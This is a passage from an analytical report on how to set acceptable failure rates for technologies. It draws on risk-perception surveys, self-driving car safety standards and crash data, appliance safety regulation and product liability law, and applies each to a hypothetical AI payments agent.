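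By 2013, the demand for more safety had fallen by about half. Respondents wanted more safety in 26 percent of judgements and considered the present risk acceptable in 66 percent. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the League's members may have been stricter than the general public, but find it more likely that many of the activities had become safer. Gun deaths, for example, fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011.

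The link between benefit and acceptable risk disappeared. The correlations were −0.19 in the risk group and −0.12 in the benefit group, neither distinguishable from zero. The way the study calculates acceptable risk probably explains some of this. When a person calls an activity's present risk acceptable, the factor is 1, so the acceptable risk equals the perceived risk. The more people answer this way, the closer acceptable risk comes to perceived risk, which had no relationship with benefit in either study.

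The table gives the 2013 results for five technologies that could serve as references for a new one. The acceptable level comes from the risk group, and the small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Technology | Perceived risk | Factor, risk group | Factor, benefit group | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Home appliances | 19 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 22.6 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 46.4 |
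| Prescription antibiotics | 20 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 12.2 |

Both groups wanted cars to be several times safer than they were, so a limit that lets a new technology be as dangerous as cars allows a level of risk that these people had already rejected. The safety multiplier, which is how many times safer than the reference a new technology has to be, would need to be about five to eight to match what they wanted for cars. If cars kill 35,000 people a year, this would reduce deaths to between 4,400 and 7,400. Matching the risk of home appliances would be close to what people asked for, and matching the risk of commercial aviation would be somewhat stricter.

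The last column is much harder to believe, because it implies that people would accept flying being seven times as dangerous as driving. That result comes from people rating flying as fairly dangerous and then saying its present risk was fine. The factors are more useful than the acceptable levels, since they at least show which technologies people want changed.

Even the factors need careful interpretation. A factor of 7.9 could mean that everyone wanted cars to be about eight times safer, or that three people in ten wanted them to be 1,000 times safer and the other seven were content. Handguns had the highest perceived risk on the list but factors of only 1.1 and 1.0. Averages like these could mean that people were generally content, or that one person wanted a tenfold reduction in risk and another would allow a tenfold increase. The risk group wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, although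 skiers choose the risk and others can stay away. These oddities are a reason not to use 7.9 as an engineering target, but they don't cast much doubt on the finding that people want safer cars.

### How much weight the answers can bear

With 75 or 76 participants, both studies were too small to represent a country. The League's members were generally liberal and concerned about the environment, and 52 percent of the 2013 sample were Democrats, compared with 31 percent of Americans at the time. The choice of group can change the results a great deal. In *Rating the Risks*, League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while Active Club members ranked it eighth.

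One reply is that some of the results recur in very different groups. *Rating the Risks* found the same two dimensions among students, League members, Active Club members and experts. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, mention preliminary results from a large study around Rotterdam that also agreed with the American work. But these results concern how people perceive risk, while a tolerable failure rate depends on the adjustment factor, and people agree much less about that factor. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the 2013 participants scored 0.50 on benefits and 0.37 on risks, but only 0.21 and 0.28 on the adjustment factors. A larger sample would give a more precise average without reducing this disagreement.

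Another worry is that most people don't know the death tolls. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching materials, compares technical estimates of yearly American deaths with the estimates League members and students gave in 1976.

| Activity | Technical estimate | League members | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 150,000 | 6,900 | 2,400 |
| Motor vehicles | 50,000 | 28,000 | 10,500 |
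| Handguns | 17,000 | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Electric power | 14,000 | 660 | 500 |

League members thought that cars killed four times as many people as smoking, when smoking killed three times as many as cars. This makes a request for more safety ambiguous. Someone who believes that smoking kills 6,900 people a year and wants it to be twice as safe might be content with about 3,450 deaths, but halving the true figure would leave 75,000. Cole and Withey also describe experiments in which people could reliably tell which of two causes of death was more common only if one was more than twice as common as the other. A company's customers probably couldn't distinguish a limit of ten lost payments in a million from a limit of six.

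The usual defence of lay people's risk judgements is that they consider more than the number of deaths. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, argues that it isn't entirely accurate to call these judgements irrational, because people also consider catastrophes, control and threats to future generations. Slovic and colleagues add that lay people's estimates of yearly deaths somewhat resemble the technical ones, but their ratings of risk also depend on other things. This is a good reason to listen when people say they dread something, but it doesn't help someone who has to convert their answers into failures per task, because a person can have sound reasons for disliking a risk and still be wrong about its size.

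Answers can also depend on how researchers word the question. If the payments company tells one group of customers that 99.999 percent of payments arrive safely, and tells another that ten customers a year will each permanently lose $10,000, the second group may well ask for more safety, even though both statements describe the same million payments. The scale can also affect the answers. Participants in both studies could use any number from 10 upwards, yet the highest average risk rating was 250 in 1978 and 77 in 2013, so an acceptable level of 20 may not mean the same thing in the two studies.

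Researchers can check for some of these effects. Fox-Glassman and Weber varied the order of the 30 items and detected no difference. They also compared people who had just thought about risks with people who had just thought about benefits, and found no significant difference overall in their adjustment factors. But for motor vehicles the two groups gave factors of 7.9 and 4.7, a gap that would matter to a regulator who had to choose between them.

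Respondents also give up nothing for the safety they request, unlike the drivers in Starr's records. They read in the instructions that lower speed limits and weaker drugs have drawbacks, but not how large those drawbacks are. Someone might ask for cars to be eight times safer and then vote against the speed limits and road taxes this would require.

Still, people can drive every day and think cars are too dangerous. One driver can buy a car with better brakes but can't redesign a junction or keep drunk drivers off the road. On benefits, Cole and Withey similarly question what it means to ask people how much they would pay for cars or electricity in a society built around both, since few could do without them. The survey let people object to risks they had no practical way to avoid, and accident records don't show those objections.

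Cole and Withey concluded that it would be premature to specify any threshold of socially acceptable risk. They argued that nobody knew how much perceived risk affected real decisions, such as whether to oppose a new power station. Other critics thought the surveys left out politics. Slovic and colleagues report that Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky accused this kind of research of ignoring the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas argued that the real dispute was about which institutions should decide and who should bear the hazards. Slovic and colleagues replied, reasonably, that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it cannot settle every question, but this gives surveys a smaller role than setting the limit.

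### Asking about AI

Recent research on AI uses the terms "dread" and "unknown risk" more often than it repeats the measurements behind them. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, but they take this from earlier studies. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* applies the approach to particular uses of AI, in terms of how subjective each task is and how risky an error would be. It notes that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. Others have applied the approach to self-driving cars. None of this work gives AI agents a position on the two dimensions that an analyst could compare with the positions of cars or vaccines.

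The nine characteristics suggest how customers might see the payments agent. It is new, they did not choose it, they cannot control it, and they may discover a lost payment only weeks later. A misdirected payment is very unlikely to kill anyone, which should keep dread low. But if a single faulty update made the agent misdirect thousands of payments in one afternoon, the harm would look more like a catastrophe than a series of separate mistakes.

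In the 2013 data, activities that rated higher on unknown risk had lower perceived risk on average, while those that rated higher on dread had higher perceived risk, so novelty alone does not necessarily make people stricter. Food colouring, for example, was among the least well-understood items but had one of the lowest risk ratings. Together, the two dimensions explained only about a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk.

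Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94 percent of 933 Australians surveyed expect AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. This standard is demanding, since the Americans surveyed in 2013 thought aviation itself could be slightly riskier. Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. If a company treated each task as a flight, its payments agent could have one serious failure every 30 years. But the respondents were judging AI in general, and they probably wouldn't demand the same rate for a lost payment as for a plane crash.

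Some questions in the Australian survey did involve trade-offs. Noetel reports that 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life. These trade-offs are hypothetical, but the answers are more informative than a simple request for safety because respondents had to give something up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) also found reluctance among the national security professionals it surveyed, a majority of whom put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

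An average can still hide large differences between respondents. Rafe and colleagues analysed nine questions about the risks of AI from a survey of 5,255 American adults and sorted the respondents into four groups. The largest group, 43 percent, was concerned but pragmatic, and another 29 percent were extremely alarmed. People who worried more about AI also tended to see driving hazards in their community as more serious. A survey about AI may therefore partly measure how much its respondents worry about hazards in general.

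The payments company would learn more by asking customers about its own agent and including a price in the question. It could ask whether they would pay four cents more per payment for a second check that prevents five of the ten losses per million payments. The question would also have to specify who bears the loss, because the answers would probably depend on that.

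## Cars and the human driver as a standard

Self-driving cars are probably the fullest test so far of using human drivers' record to set a machine's acceptable failure rate. Governments have decades of accident records for human drivers, and researchers have asked people how much safer than a human driver a machine would have to be. Regulators in Britain and at the United Nations have also had to write down a standard.

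### The death rate on American roads

In the first half of 2026, 1.02 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. That is roughly 0.3 deaths per million hours of driving if the average speed is 30 miles an hour, or 0.4 if it is 40. These are hours of vehicle use, whereas Starr counted hours of each person's exposure, and the deaths include pedestrians and cyclists as well as people in cars.

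The figure also depends on who is counting. The non-profit National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put the rate for the same six months at 1.12, with 18,460 deaths against NHTSA's 16,750. The council includes deaths on private property, such as driveways, and deaths up to a year after the crash, while NHTSA counts only deaths on public roads within 30 days of the crash. The rate is also falling. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for the whole of 2025. A limit fixed at the 2024 rate would have let machines cause deaths at a rate about 8 percent higher than human drivers did in 2025.

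### Which human driver

The national rate is an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If such drivers covered 5 percent of the miles but accounted for 40 percent of the deaths, the rate for everybody else would be about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A machine that matched the average would then be nearly 60 percent more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Someone who switched from a careful taxi driver to that machine would be less safe, even though the machine met its standard.

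In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, put forward three possible standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation by the British government, reports that everyone who responded to the commissions wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that.

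The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. "Careful and competent" was already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

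The draft principles, which the government published in June 2026, set only equal safety as the standard. Some respondents had called this unambitious for machines that never drink or get tired. But manufacturers objected that nobody had a measurable definition of a higher standard, and the government thought a higher standard would delay cars that might save lives. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) says the final statement is due before Parliament in 2027.

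The draft contains no numerical limit. Ministers considered setting one, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. They decided that British trials would be too small to show whether a company had met such a target, that crash data are unreliable in some regions, and that the results would arrive only after the decision to let a car onto the road. The draft instead describes how a car should behave, such as by anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. This approach assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as those drivers do. That may not hold, because a car could pass every behavioural test and still make a mistake that no examiner would think to look for, such as failing to recognise a person in a carnival costume. Under the draft, any data a company uses on human drivers should come from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted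 and law-abiding.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving has almost the same wording. It requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". UN News (2026) summarized this as "a competent human driver", a weaker standard because many competent drivers are not always careful.

The UN body responsible for vehicle rules adopted the text in June 2026. All the major car markets backed it, including the United States, China and the European Union, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. It was not yet in force as of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will become Regulation No. 185 six months after that date unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

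Manufacturers will have some freedom to decide who the competent and careful driver is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal that each manufacturer explain how it applies the phrase, either by comparison with a reference driver or through a list of behaviours. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Two companies could therefore both claim to match a careful driver but mean quite different drivers.

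### How much safer people want the machine to be

The Americans surveyed in 1978 and 2013 wanted cars to be several times safer than they were, so a machine that only matched human drivers might not satisfy them. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China about this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*.

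Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly assigned each person to consider either human-driven or self-driving cars. Participants read some casualty statistics, then rated a series of risks of dying in traffic crashes, from one person in 1,000 to one in 10 million each year, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". No participant compared the two kinds of car directly, so the researchers inferred the safety multiplier from the difference between the groups.

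They did this by fitting a line. The share of people who found a risk easy to accept or fully accepted it fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the risk, so they modelled the share as *a* − *b* log *f*, where *f* is the death rate and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the answers. Solving for *f* gives the death rate that a chosen share of people would accept. Dividing the accepted rate for human-driven cars by the accepted rate for self-driving cars gives the multiplier.

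Suppose acceptance falls by 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in risk, and is 13 points lower for self-driving cars than for human-driven cars at the same risk. Self-driving cars must then be 10^(13/20), or about 4.5, times safer to be equally accepted. If acceptance fell by 30 points per tenfold increase instead, they would need to be only about 2.7 times safer. A fairly small gap in acceptance can therefore lead to a much stricter safety requirement when acceptance changes little with risk.

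For deaths, the multiplier averaged 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, which Liu and colleagues summarize as four to five. Dividing the current American rate by four to five would give 0.20 to 0.26 deaths per 100 million miles. The multiplier was smaller for injuries (4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China) and property damage (3.5 in both countries). The table shows the death rates that half of the participants accepted, beside the actual rates the researchers used.

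| Deaths per 100,000 people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 8.5 | 18.8 |
| Human driving, accepted by half | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Self-driving, accepted by half | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Half of the Korean respondents would accept self-driving cars only if they were 38 times safer than the actual rate in today's traffic, and half of the Chinese respondents only if they were 376 times safer. Liu and colleagues suggest that four to five times safer might be the minimum people will tolerate, and that the much larger figures might be what they would broadly accept. They do not intend regulators to use either standard immediately. The larger figures are hard to take literally, since the respondents already live with today's traffic risk, and few people can picture the difference between one death in 100,000 and one in 450,000.

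As a check, the researchers told 120 Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risks as readily as another group had accepted those of a human-driven taxi. This fits a multiplier of five, but the researchers tested no value between one and five. At equal safety, the self-driving taxi had scored only about half a point lower than the human-driven one on a ten-point scale, so a taxi three times as safe might have been accepted just as readily.

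A Dutch experiment got a much smaller multiplier by making people trade one kind of death against another. *Death by automation* (Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) asked people in The Hague and Delft to choose between transport policies for 2045. The policies differed in how much they shortened journeys and in how many people would die each year because of conventional cars, technical failures of automated cars, and hacking or other misuse of them. From these choices, the paper estimated that people gave a death from a technical failure about 1.5 times the weight of a death from a conventional car, and a death from misuse about 2.2 times. If automated cars replaced conventional ones mile for mile and only technical failures mattered, they would have to be about 1.5 times as safe for these people to consider them no worse.

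An earlier Dutch study had found weights of 4 and 5.5, so nationality alone doesn't explain the difference from the Asian surveys. The choice experiment is probably better evidence of what people would give up, because respondents often had to accept more of one harm to get less of another. In the surveys in China and South Korea, respondents could refuse a risk without giving anything up. But the Dutch sample was small and came from a single region, while the multiplier of four to five appeared in two countries.

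### Why equal safety is not enough

Huang and colleagues attribute part of the extra weight to the Netherlands having had no deaths from automated cars, since going from zero deaths to ten looks like a bigger change than going from 600 to 610. They gave a second group forecasts in which automated cars already killed between 130 and 230 people a year. The weights fell to 1.1 for technical failures, which was not distinguishable from equal weight, and 1.7 for misuse. About two in five members of this group said they had ignored the forecasts, so the effect may be stronger among people who believe them. If this explanation is right, the demand for extra safety will fade as automated cars become ordinary, and a survey taken before then is a poor basis for a permanent limit.

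Liu and colleagues found that trust mattered too. They asked students in China and South Korea to imagine riding in a taxi driven by either a person or a machine, with the average safety of all human drivers. The students felt more fear of the machine, trusted it less and were less willing to accept its risks. Lower trust statistically accounted for the lower acceptance and fear did not, although in South Korea fear helped explain students' reluctance to ride. The students rated trust and acceptance in the same questionnaire, so the analysis can't establish that one caused the other. Some may have doubted that the machine was as safe as the researchers said. If so, part of the multiplier reflects disbelief in the safety claim, and better evidence could reduce that part.

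People also tend to think they drive better than most. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, describe research by Michael Nees in which a majority rated their own driving as above average. A driver who believes she is twice as safe as average would expect a car of average safety to double her risk, so she might refuse to ride in one. This doesn't explain why she would object to other people riding in one, since she thinks most of them drive worse than she does. Rafe and Das also cite a study in which consumers wanted less automation for themselves than for others. They describe other research in which people felt more outrage at harm caused by a machine than at the same harm caused by a person, which could lead someone to object to automated cars even if she never had to use one.

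### The cost of waiting

Waiting for self-driving cars to become safer leaves human drivers on the road, where they continue to cause deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND based their 2017 case for early introduction on this. According to Liu and colleagues, Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing them earlier could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 15 years, and in some cases more than half a million over 30 years. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and their developers could use the extra driving experience to improve them.

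Liu and colleagues reply that early crashes may lead the public to reject self-driving cars. They cite evidence that people judge a crash more severely if it involves a self-driving car. Suppose such cars did a tenth of the driving in a country with 36,000 road deaths a year, and were 10 percent safer than human drivers. They would kill about 3,240 people a year and save 360. Newspapers could name the people killed, but nobody could identify the people saved. If public anger then delayed a car that was 75 percent safer than human drivers, each year of delay at the same share of driving would result in 2,700 more deaths, as many as the early cars would prevent in seven and a half years.

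The dispute depends on how much of a car's improvement has to come from driving on public roads and how strongly people actually react to crashes. The evidence on the second question comes largely from surveys. Huang and colleagues side with RAND and argue that there would be little reason to fear a serious backlash once automated cars could halve road deaths. Liu and colleagues concede that a strict multiplier could keep cars from getting the experience they need to meet it, and suggest looking for a middle ground. *Automated vehicles* cites British research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a standard above the careful and competent driver could raise public support considerably. A stricter limit might therefore delay the first cars but speed up their adoption afterwards.

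### How many miles prove a death rate

A regulator who has chosen a death rate still has to find out whether a car meets it. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *p*, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For small *p* this is close to *e* to the power −*np*, which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies it to three possible targets, using the invented example above for the careful driver.

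| Target | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| US average, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Careful driver in the example | 0.64 | about 470 million |
| Five times as safe as the average | 0.20 | about 1.5 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need about six years to reach the first target and 29 years to reach the last. Even a car five times as safe as the average could easily fail, because it would have a 45 percent chance of at least one death in its first 294 million miles. After a single death, showing that the car was no worse than the average would take about 465 million miles in total.

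The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant and that one mile's outcome does not affect another's. A software update can change the risk, so miles driven before the update are weaker evidence about the car after it. A whole fleet may also run the same software, which makes correlated failure possible: many copies of a system fail in the same way at once because of a shared cause. Hundreds of millions of uneventful miles would provide little evidence about a fault that appears only when a city's traffic lights lose power.

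### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates after fewer miles. The British consultation cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, on 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. They had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall.

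An 85 percent reduction makes the cars about 6.7 times as safe as the human benchmark, which is more than survey respondents in China and South Korea asked for. But the consultation treats that benchmark as an average driver. If impaired and distracted drivers raise the rate of serious injuries by as much as they raised deaths in the invented example, Waymo's cars would still be about four times as safe as a sober, attentive driver. The consultation also mentions an operator that compares its system with an ideal driver who never gets tired or distracted, a benchmark closer to the British standard.

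The same miles are too few to establish much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would show only that Waymo's rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles, five times the national rate.

The results also come from one company in a few American cities, and the consultation cautions that results may differ for other operators and on British roads. Waymo carried out the crash research itself and supplied the data for the insurance study. It has driven many more miles since January 2025, but more driving in the same cities would not show how its cars perform on snowy country lanes.

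### From miles to tasks

A person and a machine can drive the same mile, so crashes per mile measures both on the same basis. An AI agent's tasks vary much more than miles do. Paying an invoice and renegotiating a contract each count as one task, so the average failure rate across both would fall whenever a company gave its agent easier work. Comparing agents with people is fairer within one narrow kind of task, such as paying invoices of a similar size to known suppliers.

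Driving is also unusually well recorded for a human activity. Police forces and insurers record crashes independently of car makers. But when a clerk pays the wrong supplier, perhaps only the clerk and the supplier find out. A company that wants to hold an AI agent to a human standard may first have to start counting its staff's mistakes.

A self-driving car has one bounded task, and the British draft would allow it to drive itself only within the limits of its design. An agent with access to email, files and a bank account can do damage unrelated to the job it took over. It might misdirect payments at the same rate as the clerks it replaced and also delete the ledger. Comparing the rates of misdirected payments would not reveal the deletion.

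The multiplier of four to five transfers to AI agents less well than the rule of three does. Participants were thinking about cars, and they asked for less extra safety when only property was at stake. The rule of three applies to any long run of independent trials, and a busy agent can accumulate trials quickly if someone checks the results. A company could also follow Waymo's example and count milder failures, such as misdirected payments that were recovered. It would still need evidence that the mild failures predict the serious ones, because an agent that rarely pays late may still be easy to fool with a forged invoice.

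## Household appliances and the law of defective products

Regulators set numerical limits for airliners and nuclear reactors, but the United States has no official limit on how many house fires clothes dryers may cause. Manufacturers, testers, regulators and courts each influence how safe a dryer has to be, and society tolerates the fires that remain. Americans seem fairly content with the result, since respondents to the 2013 survey wanted home appliances to be about as safe as they already were.

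### Staying safe after a fault

Most appliance makers design to IEC 60335, an international safety standard, or to a national counterpart such as UL 2158, which covers electric dryers in the United States. Under both, designers must assume that parts will break. A dryer's thermostat switches off the heater when the air gets too hot. If the thermostat sticks, the heater stays on, so the dryer needs a separate cut-off that breaks the circuit at a higher temperature. A tester disables the thermostat, runs the machine and rejects the design if it becomes dangerous. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove that thermostats rarely stick.

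Suppose one dryer in 1,000 has a stuck thermostat and one in 1,000 has a broken cut-off. If the two faults are unrelated, about one dryer in a million has both. But if a single power surge can destroy both parts, the rate could be closer to one in 1,000.

An official interpretation in IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, the text of the standard, applies similar rules to the software in protective circuits. The software has to meet the requirements of class B if its failure would be hazardous only when something else in the appliance had also broken, and the stricter requirements of class C if its failure would be hazardous by itself. According to Electronic Design's *The Impact of EN 60335 on Electrical Appliance Safety*, testers also impose further faults on a protective circuit in addition to the first, whereas standards for medical and IT equipment require safety only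 after single faults. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so engineers have to judge which ones to test.

The manufacturer usually sends samples to an independent certifier, such as the American company UL. If the samples pass, the certifier lets the manufacturer put its mark on the product and later inspects the factory to check that the machines still match the samples. A dryer either passes or fails, and a buyer can't tell from the mark how many fires to expect per million dryers.

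Once the dryers are in people's homes, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, looks for problems that the tests missed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a legal overview from 2018, describes how the commission collects injury reports from dozens of emergency rooms and buys death certificates for deaths that probably involved a consumer product. Companies also have to report certain risks to the commission. The commission generally can't order a recall without first holding a hearing, so it usually tries to negotiate one.

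A contested case can take years. The commission filed a complaint about a line of infant loungers in February 2022, and an administrative judge refused its request in an initial ruling almost two and a half years later (Young, 2024, *Memorandum Opinion and Initial Order Denying Relief Sought in the Complaint*).

### Dryer fires and a washing machine recall

The National Fire Protection Association's *Clothes Dryers and Washing Machines Fact Sheet* (2024) estimates that American fire departments responded to 15,970 home fires a year involving these machines between 2010 and 2014. Dryers accounted for 92 percent of them, or about 14,700. According to Montgomery County's *Clothes Dryer Fire Safety Tips*, 80 percent of American homes have a dryer. There were roughly 117 million households at the time, which implies about 94 million dryers.

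The rate was therefore about 156 fires per million dryers a year, or one fire a year for every 6,400 dryers. If a household dries five loads a week, that is one fire in about 1.7 million loads. Fires involving dryers or washing machines killed 13 people a year and injured 440, so dryer fires caused at most 0.14 deaths and 4.7 injuries a year per million dryers.

The death rate is much less stable than the fire rate. In *Home Fires Involving Clothes Dryers or Washing Machines*, Hall (2012) estimated 16,950 fires and 34 deaths a year for 2006 to 2010. The yearly number of fires then fell by 6 percent, while deaths fell by more than half. A limit based on the earlier deaths would have been about 2.6 times as high as one based on the later deaths. Hall also found that failure to clean the machine was the leading factor in these fires, so the fire rate depends on owners as well as design.

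A product can be recalled at a lower injury rate than this. In November 2016, Samsung recalled about 2.8 million top-loading washing machines in the United States after 733 reports that they shook excessively or that the top came off. The reports included nine injuries, one of them a broken jaw. That is about 262 reports and 3.2 injuries per million machines over the five and a half years the washers were on sale. Ordinary dryers may have injured more people per million machines in a single year without a general recall.

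The comparison is rough because fire departments record the fires they attend, while Samsung depended on customers to report problems. Still, it suggests that recalls don't depend on a high injury rate. Samsung's washers had an identifiable fault that the company could repair, whereas lint builds up in every dryer.

### Unreasonable risk

Congress created the CPSC in 1972 to protect the public from "unreasonable risks of injury". *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Gee, 1980), a federal appeals court ruling on lawn mowers, explains how to decide whether a risk is unreasonable. The regulator weighs the severity and likelihood of an injury against the burden a safety rule would place on manufacturers and consumers. Even a very remote chance of an extremely severe injury can be unreasonable if the rule would effectively reduce it without making the product much more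 expensive or much less useful.

Mower blades were injuring about 77,000 Americans a year, 9,900 of whom lost a finger or toe. The injuries cost about $253 million a year, or $3,300 each, not counting pain or the lost use of fingers and toes. The commission estimated that better shields would add about $4 to the price of a mower and prevent 13,000 foot injuries a year. If these injuries cost the average amount, the shields would save about $43 million a year once every mower had them. That would be more than the shields cost if Americans bought fewer than about 10.7 million mowers a year.

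Manufacturers accepted that mowers needed shields at the rear but objected to a test for shielding at the chute where the grass comes out. The court agreed with them, because the commission's evidence was a study of 36 foot injuries, only one of which had happened at the chute while the operator was holding the handle. The sample wasn't random either, so the court could not tell how many injuries the test would prevent. The commission has to show that a risk is real before it regulates. A regulator bound by this rule might not be able to act on AI agents until a fair number of people had been hurt.

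The balancing test depends on what a remedy costs. A given rate of misdirected payments can be unreasonable if a cheap check of the account holder's name would catch most of them. The same rate can be reasonable if the only remedy is paying a clerk to reread every invoice.

The CPSC oversees around 10,000 types of product but, according to the Congressional Research Service, had issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans by 2018. It has to rely on an industry's voluntary standard, rather than a mandatory rule, if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply. In practice, committees on which manufacturers have a large say therefore make much of the decision about how much harm is tolerable.

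### When a design is defective

People injured by a product can also sue its maker. American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective, and the choice between them varies by state and type of case.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The test works well for a dryer that catches fire on its first day, but less well for products that few people understand. Most customers would expect a payments agent to pay the right supplier, but they may have no expectation about how well it should detect a skilled forgery.

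The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The injured person often has to show that the manufacturer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost without ruining the product. Dryers give a rough example. The fires that NFPA counted did $238 million of property damage a year, or about $2.50 per dryer if dryers caused all of it. Deaths add about $1.20 a year per dryer, using the $9 million value of a statistical life from the earlier example. Over a 12-year life, these losses total around $45 per dryer, not counting injuries, so a redesign that prevented half of the fires would be worth a little over $22 per dryer. A manufacturer would have trouble defending a decision to leave out a $10 part with this effect, but probably not a $50 part.

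The CPSC applies a similar idea when it decides whether a product is defective. *Opinion of Acting Chairman Buerkle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part* (Buerkle, 2017) quotes its rule that there is no defect if a product's usefulness outweighs the risk and both come from the same feature. A kitchen knife cuts fingers because it is sharp, but a blunt one would be useless. For an agent, the equivalent feature might be permission to pay new suppliers. Removing it would prevent many frauds, but a clerk would have to handle every new supplier.

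A safer design can become feasible after an agent is released, so its successor could be defective even if it misdirects no more payments than the first agent did.

### Software and AI under European law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly covers software and AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

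A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large can expect, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect in the manual. An older product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

Several provisions matter for agents. A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Manufacturers are also liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, while the product is under their control. Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't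 have to explain how the AI system works, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

The directive would do little for the victims of the payments agent, however. It covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for pure economic loss. A manufacturer could be liable for an agent that deleted someone's family photographs, unless they could be restored from a backup for free, but not for an agent that sent $10,000 to a stranger. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction and reports that the bank JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent.

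Other laws and contracts may still give the victim a claim. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for European rules on AI liability after the withdrawal of a separate directive on the subject. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for agents, because researchers keep finding new ways to deceive them. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that Germany and several other countries chose to keep the defence, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

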